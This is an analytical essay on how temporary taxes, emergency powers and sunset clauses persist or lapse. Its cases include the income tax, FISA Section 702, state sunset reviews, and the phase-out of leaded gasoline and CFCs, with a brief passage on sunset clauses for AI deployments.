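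The tax returned in 1842, in peacetime. The prime minister, Robert Peel, had a budget deficit and wanted to cut import duties, so he asked for an income tax for three years. Parliament kept renewing it. In 1853 William Gladstone, as chancellor, set out a plan to end it by 1860, but the Crimean War disrupted his plan. The tax is still legally temporary and lapses each April unless Parliament imposes it again. But no government could now do without the money, so the yearly vote is a formality, much like the yearly notice about Iran.

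Neither theory explains the 26 years between the repeal of Britain's wartime income tax in 1816 and its return under Peel in 1842. Peel closely copied the wartime design, but the tax lasted only once a peacetime government had revived it for a new purpose.

The United States also ended its first income tax, which Congress introduced in 1861 for the Civil War and let expire in 1872. The modern tax began in 1913, after a constitutional amendment allowed it and before the First World War. Its later history fits the ratchet pattern better. The top rate rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918, then fell to 25% by 1925, so Congress reversed most of the wartime rise but left the rate well above its 1913 level.

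The number of Americans who owed income tax rose from about four million in 1939 to more than forty million by 1945, as the Second World War expanded the tax. To collect from so many people, Congress required employers to withhold the tax from wages starting in 1943. Milton Friedman, then a Treasury economist, helped design the system and later regretted that it had made larger government possible. Withholding outlasted the war because the Treasury depended on the steady revenue, employers had built it into their payrolls, and workers no longer had to pay a large sum once a year.

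Congress introduced the federal telephone tax in 1898 for the Spanish-American War and repealed it in 1902. It brought the tax back in 1914, repealed it in 1916, restored it in 1917 for the First World War, and repealed it again in 1924. The tax that lasted began in 1932, after the Depression had reduced federal revenue. In 2006, after losing a series of court cases, the government stopped taxing long-distance calls and offered refunds, but it kept the tax on local service. Critics often cite the telephone tax as a war tax that lasted more than a century, but Congress repealed it three times. Those repeals did not stop later Congresses that needed money from reviving a tax that officials already knew how to collect.

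### Statistical tests of the ratchet

Testing the ratchet statistically requires an estimate of how large government would have become without the crisis. Suppose public spending is 10% of national output before a war, 40% during it and 15% ten years later. If spending was already rising slowly and would have reached 11% anyway, the ratchet accounts for four percentage points. But if voters were about to demand pensions and public health care that would have raised spending to 15% without the war, the ratchet accounts for none of the increase. Nobody can observe which would have happened, and researchers who assume different trends reach different answers.

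Karen Rasler and William Thompson studied Britain, the United States, France and Japan in *War Making and State Making* (1985). They found that the largest wars, which they called global wars, tended to increase spending and taxation permanently, while the effects of smaller wars mostly faded. But in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?* (1993), Randall Holcombe found little support for the idea that crises had driven the growth of American federal spending in steps. His result does not entirely refute Higgs, because a government can keep a power without spending much on it.

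The US budget office's historical tables help to explain why the results conflict:

| Share of US national output | 1940 | 1944 | 1948 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal spending | about 10% | about 43% | about 11% |
| Federal revenue | about 7% | about 21% | about 16% |

By 1948 the government had reversed nearly all of the wartime rise in spending, but only about a third of the rise in revenue. The ratchet is therefore visible in revenue but not in spending. When spending rose again with the Korean War and the Cold War, the taxes to pay for much of it were already in place. This favours Peacock and Wiseman's account, in which governments keep the capacity to tax and put it to new uses, over the simpler claim that governments never cut back.

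### Controls that ended

Governments have lifted most of the controls they placed on daily life in the Second World War. The United States ended petrol rationing the day after Japan announced its surrender, and most food rationing by the end of 1945. Price controls lasted until late 1946. By then meat had vanished from the shops because farmers were holding back their cattle, and voters blamed the controls. Truman lifted meat controls in October and nearly all the rest in November, days after his party lost both chambers of Congress.

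Britain took much longer. Food rationing ended only in July 1954, nine years after the war, and for two of those years the government rationed bread, which it had never done during the fighting. Real shortages of food and foreign currency caused part of the delay. The Conservatives campaigned against controls, won the 1951 election and removed them in stages.

British identity cards are harder to reconcile with the ratchet effect, because they were abolished after they had begun to acquire new purposes. Parliament introduced them in 1939 for conscription, security and rationing. Thirty-nine government agencies were using the register behind them by 1950. That December, a motorist, Clarence Willcock, refused to show his card to a policeman who had stopped him. The appeal judges upheld his conviction in 1951, but the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Goddard, objected to the use of a wartime power for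 routine policing in peacetime. The new Conservative government abolished the cards in February 1952. The register survived because the National Health Service had adopted it for patient records, and the service used it until 1991.

Most Covid-19 powers also ended, and did so faster. The main temporary powers in the United Kingdom's Coronavirus Act lapsed in March 2022, two years after Parliament passed it. France ended its state of health emergency in July 2022. Congress ended the American emergency in April 2023, having already ended most pandemic welfare benefits. Hungary was an exception. In May 2022, as its pandemic emergency was about to end, the government declared another over the war in Ukraine and so kept the power to rule by decree.

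These controls differed in several ways from the powers and taxes that lasted. Rationing, identity cards and lockdowns inconvenienced nearly everyone every day, so they stayed in public attention, unlike Freitas-Groff's referendum measures. Economic sanctions fall mainly on foreigners, and few Americans know of the emergencies behind them. Controls on daily life are also expensive to maintain, because officials have to print coupons, inspect shops and punish evasion, whereas a president can renew an emergency by signing a notice.

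Visibility alone does not end a temporary measure, since everyone notices income tax. Income tax survived because governments had found other uses for the revenue. Most of the controls that ended had no second use, or had one that officials could serve in another way, as the health service did by keeping the register without the cards.

Where a temporary measure benefited an identifiable group, that group fought to keep it. American price controls included limits on rents, which sitting tenants had good reason to defend. New York State took over the federal limits in 1950, and some apartments in New York City remain under rent control today. During the pandemic, the US government used a public health law known as Title 42 to turn migrants away at the border. The Conference Board notes that when the Biden administration tried to stop, a group of states went to court to prevent it. By then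 the states' main concern was migration, so the end of the pandemic gave them no reason to let the power lapse. It ended in May 2023 with the public health emergency it depended on.

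## Sunset clauses and other built-in expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a law, power or agency on a set date unless somebody renews it. The Section 122 tariff, for example, ended in July 2026 because Congress did not renew it. Sponsors of a contested law often offer such a clause as proof that they will revisit the decision. The deadline forces the law back onto the agenda, which Freitas-Groff found seldom happens to ordinary laws, but how seriously anyone then reconsiders it varies a great deal.

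### How an expiry date changes the default

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in their default. If nobody acts, a permanent law continues and a temporary one ends. The default matters because passing any law takes time, bargaining and the agreement of several bodies. During a debate on import duties in the first Congress, Elbridge Gerry argued that without an expiry date, the president or a single chamber could block repeal.

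Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have an independent 60% chance of favouring a law on the date a sunset clause would end it. If the law is permanent, it disappears only if all three oppose it, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%, so its chance of survival is about 94%. With the same support, a law that has a sunset clause survives only if all three favour it, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. The real gap is smaller, because the same party often controls all three and because supporters can amend an expiring law to win votes.

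A deadline also leaves future legislators with less control over their agenda. In 1992, according to research that Gersen cites, expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of about 56% of congressional committee chairs.

### Benefits and dangers

The US Constitution forbids Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton argued that this limit would force legislators to debate regularly whether an army was needed and give the opposition a chance to warn the public. Congress still votes on the funding, but it now debates how much to spend rather than whether to have a standing army.

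Gersen thinks temporary laws are most useful when legislators face a new risk that they don't yet understand. A first decision made in ignorance is quite likely to be wrong, and a second vote lets legislators use what they have learned since. The public may also overestimate the danger after a frightening event, and an expiry date postpones the permanent decision until the fear has faded. Lobbyists also have a reason to be more honest, because legislators who catch them misleading Congress can punish them at the next renewal. Venture capitalists similarly fund a new company in stages and keep the right to stop.

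Each of these benefits can fail to appear. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it barely affected whom employers hired. People may also behave differently when they know a law is temporary. If a tax break lasts two years, firms may rush to use it, which makes it look more effective than a permanent one would be. Firms may also put off expensive changes that a temporary law requires and wait for it to lapse, and legislators may then abandon a policy that would have worked.

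Gersen's own case study gives the theory mixed support. After the September 11 attacks, insurers told Congress that terrorism was uniquely uninsurable. In 2002 Congress agreed to cover part of their losses for three years. Insurers had sought similar federal support for earthquakes and hurricanes throughout the 1990s, so the request was less novel than they made it sound. The prospect of facing Congress again had evidently not made them more candid. At the first deadline Congress raised the threshold for payments and set another expiry date, so the second vote led to some correction. Congress has since renewed the programme three more times.

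An expiry date may also help a bad law to pass. Gersen compares the political effort of passing a permanent law once with that of passing a temporary law and renewing it later. The temporary law takes less effort overall if

T + δᵏR < P

where P is the effort of passing the permanent law, T is the effort of passing the temporary one, R is the effort of renewing it after k years, and δ is the value a legislator places on next year's effort relative to this year's. Suppose that P is 100, T and R are both 70, and renewal comes after five years. A legislator with a δ of 0.9 counts the temporary law as costing about 111, and so prefers the permanent one. A more short-sighted legislator, with a δ of 0.8, counts it as about 93. Someone who expects to have left office by then counts only the first 70. The comparison is incomplete, because defenders of a permanent law must also fend off attempts at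 repeal, while opponents of a short-lived one can simply wait. Gersen concludes that neither kind is always cheaper, but that a sunset clause moves some of the work onto later legislators.

### Whether a sunset clause wins support

In a study described in *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022), Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel examined 1,025 bills from the 2007–2008 Congress. About 13% of the bills with time limits became law, compared with 5% of the permanent ones. Using a statistical model, they estimated that a sunset clause raised a bill's chance of passage by roughly 60%. But some bills with time limits are routine renewals that Congress would pass anyway, so a randomised experiment is a useful check.

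Underhill and Ayres recruited 1,639 American adults online in 2019 and asked each to read about one proposed law on either drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. They randomly assigned each participant a liberal, conservative or neutral version. For overdoses, the liberal version legalised supervised injection sites, the conservative one increased penalties for possession, and the neutral one trained emergency workers. They also randomly varied whether the law had no expiry date, expired after five years unless Congress renewed it, or expired after five years unless the health department certified that it had worked. Participants then rated their support on a seven-point scale.

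Neither kind of sunset clause significantly raised support overall. Both raised support for the conservative laws, mainly among liberals, but neither made conservatives more willing to accept the liberal laws. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect, because only one side made a concession. Requiring proof that the law worked made no significant difference compared with an ordinary expiry date.

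The overall result is more reliable than the partisan one. The researchers had not predicted an asymmetry, their sample was too small for firm conclusions about liberals or conservatives separately, and they did not correct for the number of comparisons made. Their participants were members of the public, whereas Fagan and Bilgel studied legislators, who bargain over votes, so both studies could be right.

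Participants who read about a sunset clause also thought Congress was less likely to keep the law if it proved ineffective. A sunset clause can reassure people that an ineffective law will be corrected, even when it doesn't persuade them to support the law. That reassurance is justified only if the later review is genuine.

### The state sunset reviews

American states tried to make reviews of their agencies routine. In 1976, with encouragement from the citizens' lobby Common Cause, Colorado passed the first law that scheduled regulatory agencies for abolition unless the legislature voted to keep them. By 1982, 36 states had similar laws. The laws' sponsors hoped to remove boards and agencies that had outlived their purpose.

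By January 1989 the states had abolished 325 bodies, about 13% of those they had reviewed, and most of the abolished bodies were minor. Young federal programmes, which had no general system of review, ended at a rate of 1% a year, which would amount to about 11% over a dozen years. The comparison is rough because a state licensing board differs greatly from a federal programme, but it gives little sign that the reviews greatly increased the rate of abolition. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi guessed that, even without a sunset system, legislatures would have repealed the trivial rules they ended under it.

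The reviews were expensive because agencies had to prepare a defence and legislative committees had to hear it. The people who benefited from an agency had a strong reason to attend, while the general public did not. A survey by Richard Kearney, cited by Underhill and Ayres, found that twelve states had discontinued their reviews because of the expense, heavy lobbying and disappointment at how few agencies closed. Texas and Colorado kept their reviews, which have often changed how an agency works instead of closing it.

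Texas also shows how a deadline can give a politician leverage over an unrelated matter. In 2017 the state's medical board was about to expire, although almost nobody wanted to stop licensing doctors. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick held up the bill to extend the board so that he could force a special session on other measures, including restrictions on transgender people's use of public bathrooms. The legislature extended the board in that session but did not pass the bathroom restrictions.

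### Deadlines that Congress met and deadlines it missed

Some of the best-known American sunset clauses had very different results:

| Measure | First expiry date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act (2001) | End of 2005 | Congress made 14 permanent in 2006; the other two lapsed in 2020 |
| Income tax cuts of 2001 | End of 2010 | Congress extended them for two years, then made most of them permanent |
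| Individual income tax cuts of 2017 | End of 2025 | Congress made most of them permanent in July 2025 |
| Assault weapons ban (1994) | September 2004 | Lapsed |
| Larger child tax credit (2021) | End of 2021 | Lapsed |

The Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the September 11 attacks, shows how much a review depends on what the reviewers know. Section 215, one of the two powers that kept an expiry date, let investigators demand business records, and the National Security Agency used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Congress extended the power in 2010 and 2011, when the public and many legislators did not know about this use. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, revealed it in 2013. At the next deadline, in 2015, Congress let the power lapse for a day and renewed it only with a ban on bulk collection. The earlier deadlines had forced votes, but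 most voters and many legislators could not notice a mistake (premise 1) until the leak.

The tax cuts were temporary for a different reason. Republicans had a Senate majority but not the 60 votes out of 100 that most bills need to overcome a filibuster, so they used a procedure called reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority. Under that procedure, senators can challenge any provision that would increase the deficit beyond the years the budget covers, usually ten, so Republicans gave the cuts expiry dates. The dates also made the cuts look cheaper. The official estimate for the 2017 law was $1.5 trillion over ten years, but Underhill and Ayres cite a budget watchdog's projection of $2.2 trillion without the sunsets. Congress later renewed the cuts, as the watchdog had expected.

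In 2025 Senate Republicans used reconciliation again to make most of the 2017 individual tax cuts permanent. They measured the cost against a forecast that assumed the cuts would continue, so extending them counted as free. The cost of the years after 2025 therefore never counted against the limit, either when Congress first passed the cuts or when it extended them. Congress had used the expiry dates to get around a budget rule, not to test the cuts.

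They also left Congress with an unattractive default, because expiry meant higher taxes for most households. Opponents still won a partial reversal at the first deadline. In January 2013 Barack Obama agreed to keep the lower rates for nearly everyone but insisted on restoring the old top rate for individuals earning more than $400,000.

A sunset clause can remove a safeguard as easily as a dangerous power. The 1994 assault weapons ban lapsed even though George W. Bush had said he would sign a renewal. In the Senate, 52 members voted to add a renewal to another bill, but that bill failed, and House leaders never held a vote. The law had required the Justice Department to study the ban's effects, but researchers found it too early to judge them because the ban exempted guns and magazines that people already owned. Press reports that Gersen cites attribute the lapse to lobbying by the National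 Rifle Association and election-year politics. Supporters have since repeatedly tried and failed to restore the ban.

The larger child tax credit gave families monthly payments for about 60 million children. Democrats needed all 50 of their senators to extend it, and Joe Manchin refused. By the Census Bureau's broader measure, child poverty rose from 5.2% in 2021 to 12.4% in 2022, partly because other pandemic aid had also ended. Extra unemployment benefits lapsed in September 2021. Larger subsidies for health insurance lasted longer because Congress extended them once, but they lapsed at the end of 2025 despite a 43-day government shutdown over the issue. Ragusa argues that people who would lose from a repeal often prevent it, but these benefits expired without one, so the people who relied on them needed Congress to vote for an extension.

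In these cases, the result depended mainly on who held power at the deadline, much as with repeal. The cases are prominent examples, not a random sample. Gersen knew of no comprehensive study, and found that some measures were renewed with little debate, some were renewed after thorough revision, and some expired.

Experience with one temporary law appears to have led Congress to let it expire. In 1978, after the Watergate scandal, Congress passed a law creating independent prosecutors to investigate senior officials. The law was initially set to last five years. Many Republicans turned against it when a prosecutor pursued members of the Reagan administration, and many Democrats did when another pursued Bill Clinton. Congress let the law lapse at its 1999 deadline.

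### Section 702, a lapsed law still in use

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let US agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. A special court approved the general procedures for up to a year at a time. Agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025. They also collected messages between those targets and Americans, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) could search these messages without a warrant.

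Congress passed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Each renewal reopened the debate over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. In 2024 a proposal to require warrants failed in the House on a 212–212 vote, but Congress did write the FBI's internal approval rules into law. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The approaching votes may have encouraged this restraint, although the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had also criticised the FBI.

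The last renewal of Section 702 was short, and Congress then moved the deadline to June 12, 2026. In March the government obtained the court's approval for another year of collection. That spring Donald Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, as temporary head of the intelligence agencies, and Democratic support for renewal collapsed. *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that an attempt at a temporary extension failed "in bipartisan fashion". Section 702 was then repealed automatically.

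Collection under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) continued the day after the law expired. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause keeps existing court approvals and orders to companies in force until they expire. The FISA court can still compel companies to comply, and they remain protected from lawsuits. In 2008, the court upheld similar orders under an earlier surveillance law that had lapsed. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027.

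After that, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target and will have to show evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The court usually handles hundreds of such applications a year, so individual orders could not replace a programme with 350,000 targets. Six days before the lapse, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to prepare an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. An executive order of this kind would let the president replace a power that Congress had declined to renew.

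Congress had still not restored Section 702 by early December. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and supporters of surveillance in both parties began trying to renew the section before the new Congress took over in January. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wanted to act quickly because he expected the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". More than 25 civil society groups objected to adding the renewal to the bill without a proper debate and vote. In mid-November negotiators had not decided whether to include it.

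The lapse ended the legal authority for new approvals, but existing ones can still be used, so for nine months it will have reversed the decision in only one of the four senses. It also changed the bargaining, because supporters of surveillance now need a majority to bring the section back, and supporters of a warrant requirement can block them. Senator Ron Wyden, who has sought such a requirement for years, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026).

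The transition clause probably made it easier for Congress to let the section lapse, because legislators could vote against an extension without immediately cutting off intelligence. An abrupt end can be dangerous, which gives legislators a reason to renew a flawed arrangement. But a long transition also gives the users of a power time to restore it, and in this case they had secured another year of approval three months before the deadline.

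### Intelsat's interim agreements

At Intelsat, the satellite organisation MacAskill cites in support of his reauthorization clauses, a dominant member gave up control after a planned review. The United States and a small group of mostly Western countries founded Intelsat in 1964 under interim agreements. Comsat, an American company, managed the system and began with about 61% of the votes. The agreements required the governing committee to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the members opened a conference in Washington the following month. Under the permanent agreements, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes, and management passed from Comsat to Intelsat's own staff by the end of the 1970s.

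The interim agreements had no true sunset clause. They stayed in force until permanent ones replaced them, so delay favoured the Americans. The talks were slow, and the permanent agreements took effect in February 1973, about three years later than planned.

The Americans probably negotiated seriously because they needed the other members. A deadline for talks would have achieved much less if Comsat had been able to run the network alone. A satellite call requires a ground station at each end, and other governments controlled the stations and telephone networks in their own countries. European governments were also developing satellites and rockets, so they could threaten to build a rival system. Membership had grown to more than 60 countries by the conference, which made an American majority harder to defend. Everyone had also accepted from the start that the first division of votes was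 provisional.

### Choosing who acts, by what majority and on what evidence

A sunset clause for an AI deployment would do little if the deployment's main user could renew it alone, as presidents can with national emergencies. Even when a legislature decides, its leaders can put the renewal into a bill that few members dare to reject, or hold up a necessary renewal to extract something else, as in Texas. Guaranteeing a separate vote on the renewal would reduce both problems. The clause should also limit how long permissions granted before the deadline can last after it, because otherwise the user could obtain a long one just before the deadline.

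The majority required for renewal should depend on whether wrongly renewing or wrongly ending something would be worse. If wrongly continuing a deployment could cause lasting harm, it makes sense to require more than a simple majority to renew it, even though some useful systems would be lost. The same rule would be harmful for a law that restricts AI, because a minority could remove the safeguard by blocking its renewal, much as House leaders ended the weapons ban by not holding a vote. Expiry dates therefore suit permission to use risky systems better than they suit rules that limit those systems' risks.

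There should be a separate deadline for evidence, early enough for outsiders to examine it before the vote. Where renewal depends on an evaluation, as in one version of Underhill and Ayres's law, a positive result can either renew the law automatically or only permit the legislature to renew it. The second option is safer where the evaluator might be wrong or under pressure, but it requires another vote. Either way, the evaluator should be independent of the people who run the system and able to see how they actually use it. Congress twice extended Section 215 when many of its members did not know how it was being used.

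## Ending the use of leaded gasoline and CFCs

A legislature can let a law expire, but people rarely give up a technology until they have a replacement. By 1970 most of the world's cars ran on leaded gasoline, and most refrigerators and spray cans contained chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy the ozone layer. Both products have since almost disappeared from use, but much of the harm they did remains.

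### The 1925 review of leaded gasoline

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead prevented engine knock, which wastes power and damages pistons. Ethanol also prevented knock, but an engine needed far more of it and no company could patent it. Leaded gasoline went on sale in 1923. In October 1924 five men who made the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died after hallucinations and convulsions, and more than thirty others fell ill. New York City and several other places banned the fuel. In May 1925 the US surgeon general, Hugh Cumming, held a conference on its safety, and Ethyl, the company that sold the additive, suspended sales.

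In 1925, Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning from exhaust would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public and the government noticed the danger. Collingridge described the same dilemma 55 years later. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the lead additive an "apparent gift of God" and argued that fear alone was no reason to give it up.

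Cumming appointed a committee of scientists, who had about seven months to investigate. They examined 252 men in Ohio, mainly drivers and garage workers, and reported in January 1926 that they saw no good grounds for a ban. They also warned that longer exposure or wider use might reveal harm that their study had been too short to find, and urged the government to fund further research. Sales resumed, but the government never did the research. In 1959 Ethyl asked to put more lead in gasoline. The Public Health Service agreed, although it regretted that nobody had carried out the studies recommended in 1926. The government had approved the fuel on the understanding that it would review the question later, but it had not scheduled a review or set aside money for one.

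Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, was the leading authority on lead for most of the next forty years. His laboratory at the University of Cincinnati relied on money from the lead, car and chemical industries. Kehoe held that lead occurs naturally in the body, that people excrete what they absorb, and that lead does no harm below about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. American health officials now treat 3.5 micrograms per decilitre as high for a child. To show that lead was natural, Kehoe tested Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic, but they ate from lead-glazed dishes.

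Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, discovered lead pollution by accident. He was measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, and stray lead contaminated his samples. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried roughly a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. An oil industry group then stopped funding his work. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, but not how much harm ordinary exposure did, and for decades most of the evidence on that question came from scientists paid by the companies selling lead. Premise 1, that someone will notice the mistake, failed in this case.

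### The phase-down in the United States

The need to protect catalytic converters was the main reason for the first large cut in lead. In 1970 Congress required carmakers to reduce several exhaust pollutants by about 90%, and they chose to do it with these converters. Lead coats the catalyst and stops it working, so General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, needed lead-free fuel. From 1974 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made large filling stations sell it. Owners of older cars could still buy leaded gasoline, so they did not have to scrap working cars.

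The EPA also ordered refiners, on health grounds, to cut the lead content of gasoline, and Ethyl sued. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the order by five votes to four. The majority held that the agency could act on a significant risk of harm without first proving that exhaust had injured people, a burden of proof that Ethyl's critics had faced since 1925.

Small refineries found it expensive to make good gasoline without lead, so in 1982 the EPA let refiners trade lead credits. Suppose the limit is 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline, and a modern refinery and an older one each make ten million gallons. If the modern refinery adds only 0.9 grams per gallon, it can sell its unused two million grams to the older one, which can then add 1.3 grams per gallon. The total is the same as if both had added 1.1 grams, but the refinery that can cut lead more cheaply makes more of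 the reduction.

From 1985 refiners could also save credits for later, which rewarded those who cut lead early. The EPA estimated that this option alone would save refiners more than $200 million. The agency lowered the limit to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and to 0.1 grams in January 1986, and the trading scheme ended at the close of 1987.

A national health survey happened to be taking blood samples while the early cuts took effect. Between 1976 and 1980, refiners roughly halved their use of lead, and the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37%, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre. The Reagan administration had been considering loosening the limits on lead to help refiners, but tightened them after seeing this evidence.

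The EPA estimated in 1985 that its new limit on lead in gasoline would cost refiners about $600 million in 1986 and produce benefits of about $7.8 billion. Most of the benefit, $5.9 billion, came from lower blood pressure in adults, the least certain part of the estimate. Without the blood pressure benefit, the total was still about three times the cost, and nearly half of that was savings on car maintenance. Premise 4, that those who must act will bear the cost, was therefore easier to satisfy than the industry's resistance had suggested, though refiners paid only because the law required it.

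A ban on leaded gasoline for road vehicles took effect in January 1996, when leaded gasoline made up less than 1% of sales. The average blood lead level of children aged one to five fell from about 15 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to about 0.8 in 2011–2016. The decline in leaded gasoline explains much of this fall but not all of it, because food companies also stopped sealing cans with lead solder and fewer children lived with lead paint.

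### The last countries and the last aircraft

More than 100 countries still used leaded gasoline in 2002, when the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) began a campaign against it with governments and companies. One obstacle was Innospec, the main remaining manufacturer of the lead additive. In 2010 it pleaded guilty to bribing foreign officials. Its bribes in Indonesia were meant to delay the switch to unleaded fuel. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded gasoline for cars, in July 2021, a century after Midgley's discovery.

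UNEP credits the worldwide phase-out with preventing 1.2 million early deaths and saving $2.4 trillion a year. These figures rely heavily on applying American results to countries with different incomes and exposures, so they are much less reliable than the blood measurements.

Small piston-engine aircraft still burn leaded fuel, though jets do not. The usual grade in the United States contains up to about two grams of lead per gallon, roughly what car gasoline contained around 1970, and these aircraft are the country's largest remaining source of lead in the air. In 2023 the EPA formally concluded that their emissions endanger public health. But under a law Congress passed in 2024, airports that sold leaded fuel in 2022 must generally keep it available until the end of 2030, or until they can offer an unleaded fuel that suits nearly all piston aircraft. In Alaska the date is 2032. California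 will ban sales from 2031.

The federal government approved an unleaded replacement for leaded aviation gasoline in 2022, but some aircraft owners have reported damage to paint and seals. An engine failure is much more dangerous in an aircraft than in a car, so regulators have been reluctant to withdraw the leaded fuel before pilots trust a new one.

### From the CFC warning to the Montreal Protocol

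Midgley also led the team that developed CFCs as refrigerants in 1928. Earlier refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people if they leaked. CFCs were neither toxic nor flammable, and they hardly reacted with anything. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland pointed out that this stability would let them drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

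Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step releases the chlorine atom, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they were dangerous. Many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays before the government banned most of them in 1978. Manufacturers switched to pumps or to cheaper propellants such as butane. But most other countries did not follow, and the use of CFCs in refrigeration, foam and cleaning fluids kept growing. By the mid-1980s this growth had made up for the fall in their use in aerosols.

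In May 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third. An American satellite had also recorded very low values, but software had marked them as probable errors, and NASA scientists were still checking them. Human influence on the ozone layer had probably begun much earlier, before anyone suspected a problem, according to computer simulations of the atmosphere in *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*.

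Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify a drastic cut. Later that month an international panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well, and within days DuPont said that it would phase out CFC production, keeping a promise it had made about 13 years earlier. By then the company was developing substitutes, and the treaty would restrict its competitors too.

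The protocol also included a process for revising it. According to the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), a report by UN-backed scientists published online by the US atmospheric agency NOAA, the treaty's members must reassess its controls at least every four years and appoint expert panels to advise them. They can speed up existing cuts by a two-thirds vote that binds every member, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each country must ratify. In 1990 they agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries up to 1996. The review of leaded gasoline promised in 1926 had no timetable, and no body was required to act on its results.

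### How substitutes, trade rules and the fund worked

Ending the use of CFCs was affordable partly because different users could switch to different alternatives. Electronics firms learned to clean circuit boards with water or to make boards that did not need cleaning. Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners moved first to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine. The large chemical companies sold many of these replacements, so they could make money from the phase-out.

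The Montreal Protocol's trade rules discouraged countries from staying outside the treaty. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members and later had to stop selling CFCs to them. Members also restricted imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Each new member therefore reduced the market open to non-members. The rules also made it pointless for a company to move its CFC factory to a country outside the treaty. The protocol now has 198 parties.

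Poorer countries had until 2010 to phase out CFCs, and from 1991 the Multilateral Fund paid their net cost of switching. If converting a refrigerator factory cost $1.2 million but saved $200,000 in running costs, the fund would pay the $1 million difference. Firms that would not have paid for conversion themselves therefore had little reason to resist it. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund's next three years, though $335 million of this was carried over, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty. By the Secretariat's count, countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

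This evidence supports a qualified version of premise 4. Most of the companies and governments that had to act did so, but rich countries paid much of poor countries' costs, and the main producers expected to sell the replacements.

### The CFC-11 found in 2018 and the feedstock exemption

In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had fallen only about half as fast since 2012 as in the previous decade. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, although countries were reporting almost no production. Measurements in South Korea and Japan, downwind of eastern China, showed that about half of the increase came from that region. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers who said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. China increased its enforcement, and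 emissions fell sharply.

Governments found the violation because scientists were measuring the air instead of relying on official reports. But according to NOAA's 2022 assessment, gaps in monitoring make it impossible to tell whether all the unexpected emissions have stopped. The stations in South Korea and Japan happened to be in the right place to detect the violation, and many other regions have no stations. At Kigali in 2026, the parties discussed new stations but could not agree on how to run them.

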